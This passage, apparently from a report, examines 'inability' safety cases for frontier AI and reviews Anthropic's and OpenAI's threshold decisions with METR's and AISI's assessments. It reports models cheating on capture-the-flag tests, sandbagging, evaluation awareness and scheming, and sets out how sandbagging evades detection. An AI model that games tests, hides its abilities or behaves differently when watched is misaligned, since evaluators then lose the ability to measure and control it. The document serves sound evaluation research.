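2. **Risk model.** This names an attacker, a method and a target. Here the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is to find and exploit software weaknesses, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the electricity or water supply.
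3. **Required capability.** To be dangerous, the model would have to make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
4. **Proxy tasks.** The model attempts capture-the-flag challenges, in which it has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them.
5. **Threshold.** The evaluators estimate how well a non-expert and an apprentice would do on the same tasks with only an internet search to help them. The model must not score above the apprentice's level.
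6. **Evaluation setting.** The model may work alone, work with hints from an evaluator, or answer questions from a person who is attempting the tasks.
7. **Result.** The model stays below the threshold in each chosen setting, and the evaluators show that they made a serious effort to bring out its full ability.

A full case would need a similar branch for each important risk model. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

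### Clearing a model or abstaining

A good proxy task is one that any model able to cause the harm could also do. A model that can't do the task therefore can't cause the harm, but a model that can do it may still be harmless. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an AI system that earns money and copies itself across the internet. Their proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid jobs. A system that can't open an account is unlikely to manage the rest of the plan, but opening one doesn't show that the system could carry out the rest.

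An inability argument can therefore clear a model or abstain, but it can't show that a model is dangerous. When it abstains, the developer has to make another argument, usually about control, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for some of their released models.

Cheating makes a high score harder to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave flag-finding tasks to five advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that gets the flag through a flaw in the test environment hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure, although finding the flaw may also take some hacking skill.

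### What a score of zero out of 40 supports

Suppose a model attempts 40 proxy tasks and solves none. The zero-failure bound from the first section applies if we count each solved task as a "failure". The model's success rate is then below 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, with 95% confidence.

This bound applies only to tasks like these 40, attempted with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. It also assumes the tasks are independent. If they are eight groups of five similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, Kaur's correction counts them as about 13 independent tasks, and the bound rises to about 20%.

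Even a success rate of 7.2% might be too high. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten such targets would have a 53% chance of succeeding against at least one. The rate supports a safety claim only if the rest of the argument connects it to real attacks. For that connection to be sound, the proxy tasks must be no harder than causing the real harm, the risk models must cover every serious route to it, the evaluators must get as much out of the model as an attacker could, and the model must not hide its ability.

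### Tasks that are harder than the harm

A test in which the model works alone can be harder than a real attack, because a real attacker can help the model. Suppose a model can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack but gets stuck at a login page any person could handle. It scores zero on the test, but it could be very useful to an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as one way cyber tests understate real risk. Goemans and colleagues reduce the problem by including settings in which people work with the model, but these experiments are expensive, and volunteers may not be as determined as real attackers. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

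The developer can also set the required capability too high. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

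Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they object that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, though this is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but they weaken Google DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.

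Proxy tasks can also become too easy to be useful. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly 100% of attempts at the longest tasks in its narrow cyber test set, which are rated at up to 12 hours. These tests can no longer show that such models are unable to cause harm. This reduces coverage but doesn't make the argument unsound.

### Attacks that nobody has listed

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts can list and test for, and novel ones, which they can't. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, revising the safety case and taking the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that damage might spread before anyone reacts, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model's weights can't withdraw the model, because other people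 have copies.

Even the list of conventional attacks may have gaps, since governments keep some methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities, which may know of attacks the developers have missed.

### Getting the most out of the model

*Elicitation* means bringing out a model's full ability. Evaluators can improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, or add *scaffolding*, software that helps it plan and carry out long tasks. They can also fine-tune it, training it further on examples of the task. Clymer and colleagues call fine-tuning on human demonstrations the "gold standard" for inability arguments, because a model that still fails after this training probably lacks the ability. But there may be too few demonstrations, or the model may be better suited to a method they don't show.

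Attackers differ in how much capability they can elicit from a model. Goemans and colleagues would accept limited elicitation effort when the risk model involves an unskilled attacker, but would require the best known methods when it involves a well-funded state. A state may also have private data on software weaknesses that the evaluators can't match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one developer's safety policy ties elicitation effort to attackers' resources without specifying what those resources are assumed to be.

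 That 2025 assessment still gave the policy 75% on this criterion.

A model's score can depend heavily on its computing budget, which is the number of tokens it may produce on a task before evaluators stop it. In its set of narrow cyber tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. In a set of 40 tasks, 8% is about three, so too small a budget could reduce a score of three to zero. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

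Third parties have also reportedly used scaffolding to get stronger cyber performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation method is only a statement about one test set-up.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model that deliberately underperforms in a test is *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models were then very unlikely to be capable of this. Researchers have since studied how well evaluators could detect it.

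In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained five models, and a blue team tried to identify which were sandbaggers. The others were decoys that performed normally but had features meant to confuse the blue team. According to AISI, reading the models' answers didn't work, because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate weaker models very closely. Prompts designed to make a model admit to sandbagging also failed. Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity, were more promising. But *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that detection became less reliable with a larger model and harder tasks.

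These experiments show that sandbagging can be hard to detect, but they don't show that ordinary models do it. AISI's researchers searched the records of their past tests and found no evidence of sandbagging. They found some models that recognised the test, and some "soft refusals", in which a model avoids a task without openly refusing it. An evaluator who overlooks a soft refusal will record it as inability.

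Changing a model can reveal more than prompting it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments with models that imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Adding random noise to a model can also expose sandbagging, because noise normally worsens performance but sometimes improves it when the model is underperforming on purpose.

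Another idea comes from tests for faked memory loss. On questions with four possible answers, someone who knows nothing gets about 25% right. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The method is also of little use for capture-the-flag tasks, because a model with no skill already scores about zero.

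A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites 2025 research in which advanced models, when asked, could distinguish records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. In one AISI experiment, an agent worked out from its surroundings and its knowledge of AISI that it was being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien warns that recognising tests could help models appear less capable or better behaved than they are.

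Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their benchmark results. In another, it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Most of this research measures safety rather than capability, but extra refusals would also lower a model's score on cyber tasks. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal this effect, because in a third study, models trained on documents about how tests work scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

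### A safety margin and what it costs

Developers can allow for some of these errors by setting a stricter threshold. Suppose a cybersecurity apprentice solves 40% of the proxy tasks, and the developer treats any model with a success rate of 40% or more as possibly dangerous. The developer gives a model 40 independent tasks and clears it only if the 95% upper bound on its success rate is below 40%. To be cleared, the model can solve at most 10 of the 40 tasks.

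Suppose skilled attackers could double the success rate that the evaluators achieved. To allow for this, the developer lowers the threshold to 20% and clears a model only if it solves at most three tasks. The table shows how often each rule would clear models with different true success rates under the evaluators' elicitation.

| True success rate | Cleared without a margin (at most 10 solved) | Cleared with a margin (at most 3 solved) |
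|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | 86% |
| 10% | over 99% | 42% |
| 20% | 84% | 3% |
| 30% | 31% | under 1% |
| 40% | 4% | under 1% |

A model with a success rate of 20% would reach 40% when attackers used it, so it should not be cleared. The rule without a margin wrongly clears it 84% of the time, and the rule with a margin does so 3% of the time. But the rule with a margin also abstains 58% of the time on a model with a success rate of 10%, which would reach only 20% when attackers used it. As models improve and approach the threshold, the developer can clear fewer of them.

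More tasks would help with part of this problem. With 400 independent tasks, the 10% model would pass the stricter rule almost every time. But the developer couldn't learn from any number of tasks whether attackers could double or triple the success rate.

AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* likewise advises, without giving numbers, that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tasks, the threshold and possible sandbagging then matter more.

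### Lists of defeaters

In safety engineering, a *defeater* is a reason why an argument might fail. Goemans and colleagues list eight for their template. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each one is to hold, using a panel of 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert.

| Defeater | Remedy suggested in the template | Estimated probability |
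|---|---|---|
| Harm from new attacks outpaces monitoring | Left for a full safety case | 71% |
| The developer is reluctant to shut the model down | Left for a full safety case | 67% |
| Some attack methods are secret | Work with national authorities | 69% |
| Evaluators choose tasks that suit their case | Outside checks on the tasks | 66% |
| Combined scores miss real-world ability | Outside checks on the tasks | 68% |
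| Evaluators don't know about others' elicitation methods | Stricter thresholds | 62% |
| Attackers have better training data | Stricter thresholds | 73% |
| The model hides its ability even when fine-tuned | Watch for sudden jumps in ability | 19% |

These percentages are weak evidence. They changed little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but copies of one small model are likely to share the same mistakes. The estimates also describe the template before a developer applies any remedies.

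Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. In the same paper, Barrett and colleagues divided the template's claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days into seven components. If all seven must hold and they are independent, each needs a confidence of 99.3% to give 95% overall, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. A complete safety case has many more components. Separate arguments for the same claim could raise the overall confidence, but only if they don't share the same weaknesses.

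In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wanted to reuse Google DeepMind's inability argument for a coding agent. They listed 11 defeaters and rated three as highly serious. First, the model might recognise the tests and change its behaviour. Second, Google DeepMind had used the same kind of test for stealth and for situational awareness, so one flaw could undermine both results. Third, extra tools or memory might give the deployed model abilities that the tested version lacked.

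They also found that the argument depended on Google's own oversight of the model, which made it partly a control argument. A company that buys the model doesn't get that oversight. Barrett and colleagues decided to drop the inability argument from a future version of their case, and they expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models.

### Objections from safety engineers

Safety cases have a long history in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and some engineers think that AI researchers have adopted the name but not enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the template's claim that the model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template cites evidence for this claim but gives no argument connecting the two. The evidence consists of plans for monitoring and emergency shutdown, which might limit the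 damage from a new attack but can't show that the model is unable to help with one.

They object more broadly that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards at the start and record how they reduced each one, from the choice of training data to the model's withdrawal. Otherwise, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the developer has already made.

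They describe the evaluation methods in this research as rigorous and think they could form an important part of a wider safety case. They also accept arguments based on judgement and doubt that formal proofs can work for large general-purpose networks.

### Replies from defenders

AISI, whose researchers helped write the template, replies that developers already make an inability argument whenever they use test results to say that a model is safe. Writing the argument down lets critics see and challenge its assumptions. Most of the defeaters in the table, for example, concern assumptions that a test score alone would leave unstated. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case likewise praised the company for publishing its argument and tests, without which they could not have found the problems.

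Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional methods can't simply be carried over to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a detailed specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing the finished product than aircraft engineers do. This answers the complaint that they rely heavily on late tests, but they still need to keep records of earlier decisions, such as which dangerous material they removed from the training data.

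Defenders of the method also limit their claims for it. Goemans and colleagues state that their template doesn't guarantee safety, and AISI recommends it only for systems with low enough capabilities. AISI also says that nobody can yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. For more capable models, it expects developers to rely on safeguards against misuse. Arguments based on safeguards will still need some inability claims, because the developer has to show that the model can't get around the safeguards.

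## Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025–2026: when a danger can no longer be ruled out

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models with baseline safeguards because it judged each one too weak to need more. It made these judgements under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy names *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Under the version in force in 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. An inconclusive test therefore led to stronger safeguards, just as a finding of danger did.

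### A biology trial close to the threshold

Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get stronger safeguards under this rule. Anthropic said at launch that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It worried that Opus 4 might help people with little expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes a controlled trial that provided part of the evidence. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the test group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times the control group's score of 25%.

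| Model | Score with the model's help | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Threshold | about 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 scored below the 70% threshold, but its margin of error runs from 50% to 76%, which includes the threshold. Sonnet 4's margin ends at 53%. This fits Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4 and not Opus 4, though the trial was only one of several tests. The trial didn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous either, because every participant's plan contained a critical failure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was too close for the company to rule the risk out, but that the company did not claim to know the model was risky.

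The stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are the fallback. Classifiers monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of weapons-related material, though they sometimes block legitimate questions too. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a file as large as the weights would take a long time to copy out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these safeguards before it had a model that might need them. Because of that preparation, Anthropic could abstain and still release Opus 4 on schedule.

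Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the safeguards if further testing cleared the model. But by February 2026 it was applying them to four newer models, including its most capable, Claude Opus 4.6. It had not repeated the trial on Opus 4.6, so the February report gives Opus 4's results instead. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in the safeguards' classifiers that it had overlooked, and revised its earlier assessment of this risk.

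OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the product as having "High" capability in biology, which triggers extra safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI can treat a model as High without finding that it has reached that level. It did so for cybersecurity for the first time in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

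### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's next difficulty concerned its threshold for AI research and development (R&D), called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it by being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model might speed up the creation of its successors, and many other risks could then arrive sooner. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model that pursued harmful goals.

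On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage important work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

The February Risk Report shows why the automated tests no longer settled the question. On most tasks in one research set, Opus 4.6 reached or came close to the highest possible score. The designer of a second set chose a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6, below which a score would count as evidence that the model couldn't match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule out that ability. The score doesn't show that the model could do the job, since the tasks were scaled-down versions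 of real projects. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been steady.

The judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The main question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought this more likely than not. They said the model couldn't manage week-long tasks with unclear goals and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

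### METR's objections to the survey

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in May 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

The most damaging objection is that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would both have ticked that box. So even a unanimous result was compatible with a substantial risk, yet Anthropic was using it to support the words "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

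Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the other 11 in the same way, so the follow-up could only make the model look weaker. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no". METR found no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, but it saw only summaries of them.

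The wording may also have led staff to give lower answers. They were told that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

A larger sample would have helped less than it seems. If all 16 had said "no" from the start, the zero-failure bound would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 17% of similar colleagues would say "yes", but it would not limit the chance that the whole staff was mistaken about the model.

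METR also questioned the specification. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology, but didn't argue that AI research would be automated first. Ruling out full automation also doesn't rule out a dangerous speed-up, because progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

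METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had shown limits to Opus 4.6's abilities, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. The clearance of Opus 4.6 was therefore probably correct, but some of the best evidence for it came from releasing the model, and a developer can't use such evidence to decide whether a release is safe.

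Anthropic had the power to veto the review. It neither vetoed it nor removed anything from it.

### A higher threshold and a new default

Anthropic had meanwhile replaced the threshold in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the company said that Opus 4.6 was becoming hard to clear. The table draws partly on a comparison in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives their own views.

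| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Fully automates an entry-level researcher's work; a second, higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Response to reaching it | An affirmative case that the company has reduced the risks | Security and alignment goals, with progress in public reports; a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation to the whole industry |
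| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied promise to pause, with an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its close competitors can all show strong safety measures |
| Overall risk assessment | Not required | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic also found it too rigid to list in advance the exact safeguards that future models would need. Williams and Freund report another reason, which bears directly on abstention. Reaching a higher threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached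 one. Saying "we cannot rule this out" was easier in biology, where the safeguards were ready, than in AI research, where it would have had much more serious consequences.

The new policy also changed the consequence of an inconclusive test. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. The new threshold for AI research applies "at the point where we determine that a model could" double the pace of progress. If the company can't decide whether a model could do this, the model is therefore treated as below the threshold. Anthropic still has to explain its reasoning in the Risk Reports, and it kept the ASL-3 safeguards for biology.

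Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company won't honor. They value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

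A harsher reading is that a test stopped clearing models, so Anthropic replaced it with an easier one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an essay on the August edition, Mowshowitz expects any leading company to behave this way. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the essay predicts, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold when technically it had not. Mowshowitz would prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

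The dates fit this reading, and the new threshold is clearly higher. But Anthropic had not conceded that Opus 4.6 crossed the old threshold, and it had already used the same measure to define the higher of its two earlier thresholds. The company's motives are hard to establish from outside. In practice, a model's ability to replace an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic was finding so hard to determine, no longer triggered anything.

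### An acceleration of 1.97

In April, Anthropic clarified that the new threshold meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. Staff who work twice as fast don't necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

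Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if the company observes *or expects* a doubled rate of progress and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of it.

The second Risk Report came out in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were now saturated, and the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February. The rating for misalignment, the risk that models act on harmful aims of their own, also rose from "very low" to "low".

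The argument about misalignment had changed too. In February, two of its four claims about Opus 4.6 were that the model couldn't undermine Anthropic's checks on its goals, and that it couldn't carry out long tasks or reason in ways that people can't follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August makes eight main claims, and only the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is about what they can't do. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to have harmful aims and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

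Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their agreement therefore depended most on limits that further progress was likely to reduce.

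On AI research, the public August report said that AI was making Anthropic's work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

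This resembles the biology trial, where Opus 4 also scored just below a threshold, with a margin of error that extended past it. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the danger and added safeguards. In August 2026 the public report presented a similar result as falling short of the threshold.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the acceleration. It reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. These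 figures are too uncertain to establish whether Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day in November, therefore agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

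On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The phrase "observe or expect" in the July policy allowed this.

Relying on expectations lets a company respond before a danger arrives. It also partly restores the caution of the old policy, because Anthropic no longer has to wait for a measurement that clearly exceeds 2. But a forecast is even harder to check than a redacted measurement. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, but it doesn't require a pause.

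### Two models that broke in every time

In cybersecurity, evaluators can build a realistic target and let a model attack it, which nobody can safely do with a biological weapon, so the evidence could go beyond "cannot rule out". During 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level, the one above High. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

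OpenAI based this on what the model had done. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because its training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer itself. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

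OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents other than Astra broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of serious harm, so the case for releasing it depended on safeguards. In tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring have to catch the rest. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

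Independent evidence followed in December. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one. AISI's earlier test network was easier. AISI describes it as a chain of 32 steps through about 20 machines, with vulnerabilities that its designers put there, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model completed it until April 2026.

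GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the runs were independent, applying the zero-failure bound in reverse to GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes shows with 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is at least 78%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

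The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Switching off the safeguards was right for measuring ability, since attackers may find a way around them, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary user of the public model could do. The other two conditions limit the finding about ability itself. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours, and AISI's runs don't show how often the models would succeed without the extra access.

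GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and never succeeded, so the head start alone can't explain the result. Its failures are weaker evidence than the other models' successes, because it might have succeeded with better elicitation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now and did not wait for a test against active defenders, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

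## Comparing the cases: when abstention makes a certifier useless

The certifiers in this table have little in common except that each can decline to give a verdict.

| Certifier | What it certifies | Guarantee | Why it abstains | How often | Fallback | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program checker | A program never breaks a rule | Proof | It finds no certificate | 2% of tiny programs for safety, 57% for secrecy | Sandbox, human review or rejection | Proof of the wrong statement |
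| Network verifier | Small changes to an image don't alter its class | Proof | Time runs out or bounds are loose | 1–14% of images | More computing time | Bugs and rounding errors |
| Randomized smoothing | The winning vote stays the same within a radius | At most 0.1% chance of error per certificate | The vote is close | 1–12% of images | More noisy copies | For text, an assumption about attacks that rarely holds |
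| Selective classification | A chest X-ray is normal | Statistical bound on the conditional error | Confidence is low | 82–92% of films | Radiologist | Error of 0.5% in one study but 7.7% in another |
| Conformal abstention | The type of attack behind an alert | Average limit on the unconditional error | No answer fits, or several do | 15% of alerts on average, from 1% to 90% | Security analyst | For science questions, errors above the limit when the mix changed |
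| Inability argument | A model can't cause a given harm | Reasoned argument | Scores are too close to the threshold | No meaningful rate | Stronger safeguards | Test budgets too small to show full ability |

The rates for programs come from Pérez-Acle, who ran every program of up to four instructions. The rates for alerts come from Li's 18 model-dataset pairs, with a 5% error limit.

These rates don't show which method is best, because they were measured on very different cases. Most four-instruction programs are trivial, for example, while some of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe leave out easy images.

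Certifiers also differ in the verdicts they can give. A network verifier can prove or disprove robustness for an image, and both verdicts count towards coverage. ChestLink, the X-ray software, can only clear a film, so it must either abstain or make a mistake on every abnormal one. In the Copenhagen study, 72% of the films were abnormal, so even a perfect version of the software would have left them to the radiologists.

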